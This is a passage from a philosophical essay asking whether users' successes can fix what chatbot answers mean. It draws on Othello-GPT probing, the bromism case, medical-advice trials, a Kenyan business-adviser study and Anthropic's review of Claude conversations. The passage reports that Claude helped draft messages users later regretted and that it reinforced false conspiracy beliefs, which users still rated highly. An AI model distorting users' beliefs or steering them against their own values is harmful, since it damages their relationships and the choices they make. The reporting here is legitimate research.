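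The hotel chatbot gives guests a time half an hour too late, and borrowed success awkwardly made the state behind that answer false. Looking at consumers inside the network avoids this result. The later layers add thirty minutes to the time in the training text. They follow the hotel's instruction correctly only if the last train leaves at 23:10, so that is the natural truth condition for the state they use.

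### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that a language model can use an internal state to keep track of something comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player turns opposing discs to her own colour by enclosing a line of them between two of hers. Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein add that when the researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the model did just as well on those games, so it had not simply memorised its training games.

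The researchers looked for a board inside the model using a probe, a separate program trained to read the model's activations. The probe guessed whether each square was black, white or empty, and was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board. This didn't prove that the model itself kept track of the board, because the activations might have contained only a record of the moves, from which the probe had learned to work out the board. So the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, and the model's moves changed accordingly.

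An Othello opening shows what to look for in such an experiment. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4. Black plays F5 and captures the disc on E5. White may now play D6, F4 or F6. Suppose a researcher alters the model's internal state so that it represents E5 as white again. On that board, F6 would be illegal, but C5, E3 and G5 would become legal. If the model starts to favour those three squares even though it was given the same list of moves, its later layers are using the altered state to work out where White can play.

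In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate several questions that people often run together when they ask whether a state is a representation. A state may carry information that isn't useful for the system's goals, that isn't in a form the system can easily use, or that the system doesn't use at all. For example, the signals leaving the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must do much more processing to make it explicit. The probe showed that information about the board was present in Othello-GPT and that another program could extract it, but only the alterations showed that the model used it.

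The difference matters more in large models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible accidental correlations between a model's activations and whatever researchers are looking for grows with the model's size. When they corrected for this, many similarities that others had reported between models disappeared. A state in a large chatbot that correlates with train times is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger if altering the state changes the departure time the chatbot gives.

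Othello-GPT developed its board state without anyone having to read its moves and play them against an opponent. If that state represents the board, then an internal state can have content without readers' successes. The experiment doesn't show whether those successes could also contribute to content. Testing that would require a case where a player's success doesn't correspond to the state of the game.

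Suppose two friends play on a real board, and the one playing White asks the model how to reply to F5. While she is typing, her sleeve catches the disc on D4 and turns it from white to black, and neither friend notices. The model prints "D6" and she puts a disc there, but it captures nothing because all the other discs on the table are now black. Borrowed success makes the model's state for D4 false, since her move would have succeeded if D4 had been white. We can't set the sleeve aside as an impediment like the jammed ticket gates, because the move depended on the colour of D4. But when the friends go back over the moves, they will turn the disc over again and say the model was right. The model had been tracking the game, in which D4 was still white, rather than the table.

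Othello is also a special case because the list of moves completely determines the position. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that its rules are like a grammar because they allow some moves and not others. A list of words doesn't determine when a train leaves, so the experiment is limited evidence that chatbots represent physical events.

### What lowers the error

In Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison with natural selection, weights get their functions from helping to reduce the loss, the measure of error in training. For a single token, the usual measure is:

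> loss = −ln P(the token that came next)

If a change in the weights raises the probability of the right token from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69. Unlike evolution, which relies on random mutations, training changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters for teleosemantics, since both processes let us distinguish normal from abnormal performance.

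Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting the next word. A state that tracks departure times could reduce the loss because departure times help to cause what people write about trains. The formula has no term for trains or readers, but that doesn't rule out representations of them. It has no term for Othello boards either, and natural selection favours frogs that leave more offspring, with no separate count of the flies they represent correctly.

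This argument doesn't extend to people who read a frozen model's answers, because they come too late to affect the loss. But someone who missed a train before the model was trained may have complained online that the last one now leaves at 23:10, and the complaint may have been in the training text. Missing the train would then have helped shape the model, though in the same way as the railway's timetable did, by affecting what people wrote.

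So M could represent the same fact that the traveller needs to be true without getting its content from her. It is harder to establish whether it does. Williams discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained on text have more similar activations for the names of similar colours. The models may be exploiting only the way people use words such as "turquoise". That usage reflects how the colours are related, so the match between the activations and the colours would be a side effect. Something like this could be true of departure times, and the simple consumer in word2vec doesn't help settle the question, since it needed only facts about words.

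Content may have sources other than a history of prediction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, which is a problem for theories that derive content from one. Nicholas Shea replies that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from what happens to him. A frozen model does not learn from what happens after it answers, so it could answer a million travellers without its states acquiring content in this way.

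### When a state is like a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when it is useful to call an internal state a belief. They look for a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to decide what to print. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
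- Coherence: the marks fit together logically, so that a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the marks in the way one would expect of beliefs when it works out what to print.

High accuracy doesn't by itself show that a probe detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true. On one set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the researchers added sentences containing "not". The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

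Use is the condition closest to success semantics. Herrmann and Levinstein expect true beliefs to explain why a model performs well even if it has no desires, so success at a task takes the place that Whyte gave to fulfilling a desire. In one of their examples, a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one for $75, and the model recommends the $50 one. A researcher then changes the model's mark for "75 is bigger than 50" from true to false. If the model now recommends the $75 record player "because it is cheaper", this is evidence that it was using the mark.

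Anyone who followed the altered advice would waste $25, so readers' interests help determine what counts as a good answer. But the researcher can tell that the answer is worse from what the user in the question wants, before anyone buys a record player. If a real customer went to the cheaper shop and found it closed, the result of the test would be the same.

The conditions also take the meanings of sentences for granted. To test whether a state is accurate, researchers need sentences they already know to be true or false, which requires knowing the sentences' truth conditions. They might learn from the test that a model marks "The last train leaves at 23:40" as true, but not what gives that sentence its truth condition.

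Readers' failures could still help researchers find out what a mark stands for. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that in the sentences researchers use, truth often coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed. Suppose that before a model was trained, hundreds of travel websites gave the last train as 23:40, while the railway's own page correctly gave 23:10. The model marks 23:40 as true, and travellers keep missing the train. A single case like this might be an ordinary false belief. If the model marked the more popular claim as true in case after case, the mark would more probably stand for what most people write. The missed trains would help reveal this, but a researcher with the timetable could find it out before anyone travelled.

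## Health questions

People already act on what chatbots tell them about their health, and doctors and researchers have recorded some of the results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. We can use the recorded cases to check whether readers do well when the answers are true and badly when they are false. If readers often do badly with true answers or well with false ones, anyone who wants to derive truth conditions from readers' successes has to explain why.

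### A man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he said he took no medicines or supplements. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water the staff offered him. Within a day he was hearing and seeing things that weren't there, and after he tried to escape, the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

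The patient had bromism, or bromide poisoning. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a reference range of up to 7.3. As he recovered, he said he had read about the harm that table salt (sodium chloride) can do and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to try cutting out chloride instead. He had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after leaving.

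The physicians never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, and from the dates they could only narrow the version down to 3.5 or 4.0. They suspect that the answer concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. In a reporter's test, described in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, ChatGPT listed bromide only as a substitute in cleaning or disinfecting and mentioned hot tubs. Neither test shows what the man read, because the answers depend on the wording of the question and on the earlier conversation.

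### False, or true of something else

Suppose the model answered "Chloride can be replaced with bromide" without naming a purpose. That is true of cleaning and false of food, as a urologist points out in The Mining Journal's *Urology pearls when AI advice turns toxic* (2025). If the man had asked what he could eat instead of chloride, the answer was false. If he had asked only what can replace chloride, it may have been a true answer about cleaning that he misapplied. He would have become just as ill either way, so we can't tell from his illness whether the answer was false or misapplied.

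Success semantics is easier to apply to his own belief. He believed that sodium bromide was safe to eat in place of salt, and eating it would have kept him healthy only if that were true. His belief was therefore false, whatever ChatGPT had printed. But he also wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and the substitution did that. The physicians attributed one abnormality in his blood partly to a shortage of chloride. Eating sodium bromide fulfilled one of his desires and frustrated another, so we have to specify the desire before calling the action a success or a failure.

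Borrowed success would base the truth condition of the state behind the answer on the man's purpose, so the condition would be that bromide is safe to eat. If a woman read the same answer and put bromide in her hot tub, the truth condition would be that bromide disinfects water. The hunters in the two valleys raised a similar problem, but each followed a convention that worked at home. The man was not following a convention of his own, and if the answer was about cleaning, he made a mistake.

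Ruyant's example of a map of Lisbon helps classify the mistake. A visitor who follows it in Brussels is misusing an accurate map, whereas a map of Brussels with a street in the wrong place is inaccurate. Ruyant uses this contrast to argue against theories in which users' intentions determine what a map or model represents. If those theories were right, nobody could misuse a map, because using the Lisbon map to find one's way around Brussels would make it a very bad map of Brussels.

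Borrowed success has the same consequence, because on this theory each reader's purpose determines what an answer is about. If someone reads a true answer about cleaning and eats bromide, the answer becomes a false one about food, so the reader can't have misapplied it. The theory therefore rules out misuse, which is the explanation of the case that the physicians think likely.

Ruyant looks instead to norms of use, some of which come from a model's makers. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms. Under these, the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and users should not rely on the services' output alone. By this norm the man probably misused ChatGPT. But a norm about when to rely on an answer doesn't settle what the answer means. If ChatGPT had told him that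 sodium bromide was safe to eat, relying on that answer alone would have broken the terms, and the answer would still have been false.

### The Oxford trial

A single case can't show how often readers go wrong with true answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, report a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions the patient in each scenario might have.

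The participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of the five courses of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314), or to a control group of 301 people who could use whatever they would use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to websites they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

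They also gave the full scenarios to the models without any participant in between:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using these models | fewer than 34.5% | fewer than 44.2% |

Participants with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

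Some of the information never reached the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something important, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of cases (GPT-4o), 67.0 per cent (Llama 3) and 73.2 per cent (Command R+), an average of 68.6 per cent. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's complaint and a well-formed question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking about the patient's history. In an older study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one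 for 66 of 80 outpatients.

More information disappeared on the way back to the participants. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had learned it from the chatbot, the proportion who made use of a relevant suggestion would be at most:

> P(participant names it | model mentions it) ≤ 0.345 / 0.686 ≈ 0.50

The models usually mentioned more than one condition (2.21 on average), and only 34.0 per cent of the conditions they mentioned were correct. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. A reply such as "This could be a migraine or a brain haemorrhage" may be true, but the reader can still pick the wrong one. *CARE-Bench* gives another example of a reply that is hard to use. A user writes "I feel dizzy", and the chatbot asks for the necessary details only at the end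 of a long answer, which a dizzy person may not finish.

The trial has a limitation that matters more for a theory of content than for doctors. None of the participants was ill or went to a hospital, and the researchers counted a response as correct if it matched the doctors' answer. Anyone marking the responses therefore had to know what "gallstones" meant, just as anyone settling the bet that the last train leaves at 23:40 has to know what that sentence means. The trial can show how often people benefit from a true answer, but not whether that benefit gives the answer its truth condition.

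### Studies with newer models

The three models in the trial date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical examinations but thought it unclear whether the people using them would do better too. One reason for caution is that results depend heavily on who is using the model. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, using the same three chatbots.

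Nobody seems to have published a trial that repeats the comparison with models released in 2026. Recent studies mostly ask something else:

- *SymptomAI* (2026) reports 13,917 conversations in which people described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to five ways of prompting the chatbot, from a structured interview to an open conversation, so the comparison is between styles of interview.
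- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran from November 2025 to May 2026. It tested whether chatbots designed to prepare patients for an appointment did so better than a minimally prompted one.
- TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes 98 patients who talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE in 2025 before seeing a doctor. Clinicians who monitored the conversations never had to stop one for safety, though they flagged one invented statement and added clarifications in five cases.

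The patients in the AMIE study went on to see a doctor, so it would be hard to trace their later health to anything the chatbot had told them. A review of the field, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that research on symptom assessment relied largely on what people said they intended to do rather than what they did. Borrowed success requires knowing what readers did with an answer and how it turned out, and that information is missing.

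### Four combinations

A reader can succeed or fail with either a true or a false answer, and the Oxford trial has an example of each of these four cases if we count advice to seek emergency care as a claim that the symptoms require it. The next section deals with advice that states no fact. The first and last rows assume that the participants followed the advice.

| Answer | Reader | Case |
|---|---|---|
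| True | Succeeds | GPT-4o recommends emergency care to a participant with the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. |
| True | Fails | A chatbot mentions a relevant condition, but the participant leaves it out of the final answer. |
| False | Succeeds | Llama 3 misinterprets the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), but the participant steers it back and reaches the right conclusion. |
| False | Fails | GPT-4o tells another participant with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room. |

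Even the last row is open to dispute. Both participants with the haemorrhage scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one whom GPT-4o told to go to hospital said that the headache had come on suddenly. The other got advice that might suit a person with a migraine. Bean and colleagues count that advice as wrong, which is sensible, since a terrible headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough. But it was wrong for the patient in the scenario, and someone could argue that it should be judged as advice for the patient described in the message, whom it might have suited.

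Patients' questions often leave out details that the right answer depends on. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined 171 questions from 73 people having Mohs surgery, in which a surgeon removes a skin cancer layer by layer. Giving the models medical background about the procedure reduced their errors overall. But when given a description of the complete procedure, six of the seven models more often went ahead with an answer before the conversation had established what stage the patient had reached. An instruction that is correct for a patient whose wound has been closed may be wrong for one who is waiting for the next layer to be removed.

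The participant with renal colic succeeded by rejecting what the chatbot first told him, so his success is not evidence that false answers help people. Some people do choose the right action for the wrong reason, though. A person who mistakes a blood clot in the lung for a heart attack, for example, is still right to call an ambulance. About 43 per cent of all responses in the trial gave the best course of action, with no significant difference between the groups, but fewer than 34.5 per cent of chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition. Some chatbot users must therefore have chosen the best course of action without naming a relevant condition.

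The results of users who trust a model's answers are better evidence of whether those answers are true than the results of careful users. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made 16 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. They didn't know that its answer or its citations were wrong for some of the questions. The model made them more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. A physician who accepts every answer is right only when the model is, so his results show which answers were true. One who checks each answer will do better, but his successes are weaker evidence that the model was right.

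The two mixed rows don't refute success semantics, because obstacles, side beliefs and luck also kept truth and success from matching in the traveller's case. But a defender of borrowed success needs some way to set these cases aside.

### Normal conditions

The obvious way is to count only what happens under normal conditions. An answer's truth condition is then the p that makes this statement correct, where N stands for the normal conditions:

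> Whenever N holds, readers who act on the answer succeed if and only if p.

This deals with the cases above quickly. The participant who ignored a relevant condition and the one who corrected the chatbot did not act on what it had told them. The man who ate sodium bromide did act on the answer he got, but a defender could say that eating a cleaning product isn't a normal use of cleaning advice.

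We can get almost any truth condition p for an answer by choosing which readers N count as normal. Suppose that 100 people read that chloride can be replaced with bromide. Ninety-five put it in their hot tubs, which stay clean, and five eat it and fall ill. If the normal readers are those who use it for cleaning, the answer is true, because its truth condition is that bromide disinfects water, but if they are those who use it in food, the truth condition is that bromide is safe to eat, and the answer is false. The figures are consistent with both choices, so the choice of N needs some other justification.

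Defining the normal use as the most common one, here cleaning, would make an answer's truth depend on how many people use the substance that way. If a fashion for low-chloride diets led 95 of the 100 to eat it, the same answer to the same question would become false. In the Oxford trial, the usual conditions didn't favour true answers either. More than half of the conversations that the researchers read closely began with an incomplete description, and most participants chose the wrong course of action.

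Requiring that the reader understood the answer would be more natural, but it is circular. This requirement excludes the man with the sodium bromide if the answer was about cleaning and includes him if it was about food. To tell whether he understood the answer, we must already know what it meant, which is what we were trying to learn from his success or failure.

Rules for using chatbots don't have this defect, since anyone can apply them without knowing what a particular answer means. According to Qazinform's *Before asking AI about your symptoms, read this guide*, an international group of patients, doctors and researchers advises people to check a chatbot's claims against reliable sources and discuss them with a doctor. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, also require users to verify the information and use professional judgement about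 patients. But if readers follow these rules, a doctor will often catch a false answer before it does harm. In those cases, readers will succeed whether or not p is true, so the statement above fails.

In the bromide case, the hospital's laboratory measured chloride in the man's blood with an electrode, which gave 126 millimoles per litre when the upper limit of normal is 108. The true level was lower, because the electrode also registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. It works properly at ordinary levels of bromide, so it has a well-defined normal condition, which is that the blood contains little bromide. In this instance, what the reading means determines which conditions are normal. One could also say that the electrode detects chloride and bromide together, and then the man's blood was a good sample and the reading was correct. The reading counts as an error only because the laboratory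 uses the electrode to measure chloride. The false reading was still useful, because chloride that high with normal sodium helped lead the doctors to the bromide.

Millikan's Normal conditions avoid the circularity because they come from a sign's history, not from its present readers. People have long told one another that one thing can replace another, such as oil for butter in a cake, and hearers benefited when the substitute worked for the purpose under discussion. Because of that history, sentences of this form are true if the substitute works for that purpose. The history doesn't supply a rule for M in a frozen model.

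By this rule, the sentence the man read was true if the conversation was about cleaning and false if it was about food. His three weeks in hospital don't show which topic it was, though the missing chat log might.

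## Business and personal advice

A chatbot could tell the traveller "The last train leaves at 23:40", which is true or false, or "Leave the restaurant at 23:15", which is neither. She could call the second answer bad advice, but it would be odd to call it false. Much of what people ask chatbots for is advice like this, so we need to know what readers' successes could contribute to the content of sentences that have no truth condition.

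Millikan illustrates the difference with a list of groceries. If a man uses it as a shopping list, he is supposed to make the contents of his bag match the list, and if he comes home without milk, the mistake is his. If he uses the same list as an inventory, the list is supposed to match the bag, and if there is no milk in the bag, the list is wrong. She calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. (The hen's food call was both at once.)

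"Leave the restaurant at 23:15" has a compliance condition, which is what a person must do to carry it out, rather than a truth condition. The traveller complies if she leaves at 23:15, even if the railway has changed the timetable and she misses the last train. Complying gets her what she wants if, roughly, the last train leaves at 23:40.

Whyte's formula can supply only the second, which is a fact about trains. That fact could be the truth condition of her belief that 23:15 is the latest she can leave, but it doesn't specify what she should do. We also need to know the compliance condition before we can apply the formula. If she misread the advice and left at 22:15, we would learn nothing from her journey about how well the advice worked.

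Millikan's theory can do more. Earlier hearers' successes help explain why "leave" still gets people to leave, so they help give the sentence its compliance condition. The traveller's own journey happens too late to help give the sentence that condition, just as it happened too late when the answer was a statement.

### Following advice and feeling better

One trial measured separately whether people followed a chatbot's advice and how they felt afterwards. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each participant spent 20 minutes talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o about their choice of health, careers or relationships.

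The researchers randomly assigned the participants to nine versions of the chatbot. Eight versions discussed a personal problem with the participant, and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, whether they were told to give advice people could act on, and whether they had the participant's personal details. The ninth talked to a control group about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Giving the chatbot the participant's details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

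The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the control group, and at the follow-up there was no detectable difference. Participants who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The researchers did not randomise who followed the advice, so people who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better.

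To say whether she had followed the chatbot's advice, a participant had to know what it was, but not whether it had helped.

The trial provides less evidence about success in Whyte's sense, the fulfilment of a desire. A woman who asked how to get a pay rise might have followed the advice, got the rise and felt no happier. The researchers also relied on what people said they had done. A filter replaced replies it flagged as harmful before anyone saw them, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when people follow bad advice. The results also come from a single conversation with one 2024 model.

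### Messages people regretted sending

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that using it had left people with false beliefs or had led them to act against their own values. The study came mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations.

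One summary describes about 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped write, then came back and expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The classifiers found signs of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018 per cent of all conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

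If Claude writes a message and adds "Send this", the user complies by sending it, even if she later regrets it. It is harder to say whether she succeeded. Suppose she wanted to hurt her former partner, did so, and wished an hour later that she hadn't. She fulfilled the desire she had when she sent the message. But on the account of desire that supplements Whyte's formula, fulfilment should encourage her to act the same way again, and her regret discourages her. Whether the advice worked would then depend on how this user felt afterwards.

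Claude's users can also give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues compared the share of positive ratings in different groups with the share overall:

| Conversations with signs that | Share of positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Claude might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions | Above the overall share |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above the overall share |
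| The user had acted against his or her own values | Well below the overall share |

The low ratings in the last row partly reflect the method, since the classifiers looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or sent angry messages as a result, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. A man who leaves his partner because he wrongly believes she is spying on him may be grateful for the advice. He rates it by whether he thinks it worked, which matters if a company trains a later model on such ratings.

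### An adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. The researchers gave 322 owners, chosen at random, access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on GPT-4, now an old model. The other 318 received links to business guides, which few of them seem to have used. The owners reported their profits and revenue in three surveys before the experiment and four afterwards.

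The latest version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. But owners whose businesses began the study below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser than without it, while those above the median may have done more than 15 per cent better. The loss is better established than the gain. If the adviser had no effect, a loss that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, and a gain that large about 7 per cent of the time.

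The stronger and weaker halves of the owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to, and it did no better than chance. The halves differed in which suggestions they carried out. Stronger owners described more unusual changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Among weaker owners, 41 per cent of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points.

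Otis and colleagues suggest that such generic measures caused the losses, but their figures give some reason for caution. Among stronger owners without the adviser, 55 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than among weaker owners who had it. The measures are therefore unlikely to be bad for every business, though they may be bad for some. The study did not randomise who cut prices, and its count combines discounts with advertising.

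The experiment also doesn't show that the same suggestion helped a strong business and harmed a weak one, because the two halves chose different suggestions from similar lists. One of the adviser's suggestions illustrates how that could happen.

### Eleven litres for the price of ten

The study's appendix includes a conversation with a milk seller from the weaker half. He had lost some customers after his supplier raised the price of milk and he raised his own. Among other things, the adviser suggested a bulk discount, such as a free litre for a customer who buys ten.

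Let s be the price at which a seller sells a litre and c the price he pays for it. An order of ten litres earns him 10s − 10c without the offer and 10s − 11c with it. As long as the second amount is positive, his profit rises if:

> new orders / old orders > (10s − 10c) / (10s − 11c)

Suppose that two sellers both charge 60 shillings a litre and sell only in orders of ten litres. The offer raises orders from 20 to 30 a week for each of them, but they pay their suppliers different prices. These figures are invented:

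| | Pays 50 shillings a litre | Pays 40 shillings a litre |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per order without the offer | 100 | 200 |
| Profit per order with the offer | 50 | 160 |
| Orders needed to earn as much as before | 40 | 25 |
| Weekly profit before the offer | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Weekly profit with the offer | 1,500 | 4,800 |

Both sellers read the same advice, understood it the same way and followed it. Their customers responded equally well, but one seller lost a quarter of his profit and the other gained a fifth. Borrowed success gives M, the state behind the advice, one truth condition for the first seller (more than 40 orders a week) and another for the second (more than 25).

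The hunters in the two valleys also ended up with different conditions, but they had given the letter "A" different meanings. The sellers agree about what the advice tells them to do, so the compliance condition is the same for both, and only the success condition varies with the reader.

Whether the advice worked also depends on the reader's aim. The real milk seller had asked how to make customers accept his higher prices. If the aim is to keep customers, the offer worked for both sellers. The experiment's main measure combined revenue with profit, and the first seller's weekly revenue would have risen from 12,000 to 18,000 shillings while his profit fell.

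### The facts behind the advice

A defender of borrowed success can reply that advice rests on factual claims, and that readers' successes give truth conditions to those claims, not to the advice itself. Chatbots often state these claims along with the advice. Otis and colleagues, for example, instructed their adviser to explain the benefits of each strategy. Readers seem to notice such reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

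Suppose the claim behind the milk offer is "Orders will rise by half". It is true for both sellers, so the first seller's loss isn't evidence against it. We can try to recover the claim from the results of many sellers, as we recovered the departure time from those of many travellers. This works if the sellers believe the claim and do the sum themselves. They will then make the offer only if they pay less than about 46 shillings a litre, because above that price a rise of one half isn't enough for them to gain. Every seller who makes the offer will gain only if orders rise by about half, which is the right truth condition.

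However, these sellers had to understand the claim before they could decide whether the offer suited them. Sellers who simply follow the advice will make the offer whatever they pay for their milk. Some need orders to rise by a quarter, others need them to double, and a seller who pays 55 shillings loses money on every order. An analyst may be able to work out from their gains and losses how much orders rose, but not how much the adviser had claimed they would, because the results would be the same if the adviser had claimed that orders would double.

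A cautious adviser might claim only that orders could rise by half. This claim concerns what the evidence leaves open, so it can be true even if no extra customer appears. Björnsson's *Strategic content* raises a problem for Millikan's theory about such judgements, and also offers a response. Whether a seller gains depends on what his customers actually do, so if we took the sellers' success at face value, we would interpret the adviser as making a bolder claim than the one it printed.

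If we isolate the facts, what is true no longer depends on the reader. But if the claims are in print, they already have truth conditions. If they are not, we can't tell from the results of sellers who simply follow the advice which claim it rested on.

### The typical seller

Another reply is that M's truth condition depends on what would make the advice work for a typical reader. The first seller's loss would then be bad luck, because he was unusual. The adviser's instructions described its typical reader as a Kenyan entrepreneur with limited resources, but both milk sellers could fit that description.

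Suppose that 60 out of 100 sellers pay 50 shillings a litre and 40 pay 40. If all of them make the offer, with the results in the table, most of them lose 500 shillings a week. But the average result is a small gain:

> (40 × 800 − 60 × 500) / 100 = 20 shillings

The offer doesn't pay if the "typical" seller is the most common kind, but it does if "typical" means average. The advice gives no basis for choosing between these meanings. The Kenyan experiment has a similar difficulty because it found no average effect, although some owners seem to have done better than they would have without the adviser and others worse.

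Chatbots sometimes give advice that suits only a typical reader. According to MIT Sloan, language models giving financial advice tended to rely on rules of thumb, and recommended overly sharp spending cuts to people who had lost their jobs, even when they had savings. The models gave better advice when the question included details such as living expenses and the risk of losing a job. A person with savings would reasonably call the first kind of answer bad advice, even if it suited most people.

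The reply works better for a sentence such as "Bulk discounts usually pay off for small shops". One seller's loss doesn't make that false, because "usually" makes it a claim about most shops. But the sentence would have the same truth condition even if no reader acted on it.

### A state that directs

If M has no truth condition, it might still have directive content. Ward (2026) argues that a state is directive only if it helps bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour, and that we should attribute such content much more sparingly. The traveller's intention to get home seems to qualify, since it would lead her to call her sister if the trains had stopped. A state that only causes the words "Offer the eleventh litre free" to appear on a screen doesn't qualify, because it is tied to that one behaviour.

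A better candidate would be a state that kept the model's suggestions aimed at the seller's profit as his circumstances changed. The milk seller's conversation is mixed evidence for such a state. After he said that he had tried selling yoghurt and it hadn't worked, the model suggested cheese, home delivery, milk-based desserts, and workshops where customers could learn to make things like yoghurt at home. But he had already written that customers didn't like his new dairy products, including cheese. To find out whether the model had such a state, researchers would have to alter its activations, as they did with Othello-GPT, and see whether its suggestions changed in the expected way.

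Even with frozen weights, a reader's failure can affect what a model prints next, but only through what the reader writes. If the yoghurt had sold out and the seller had sent the same message anyway, it would have had the same effect on the model.

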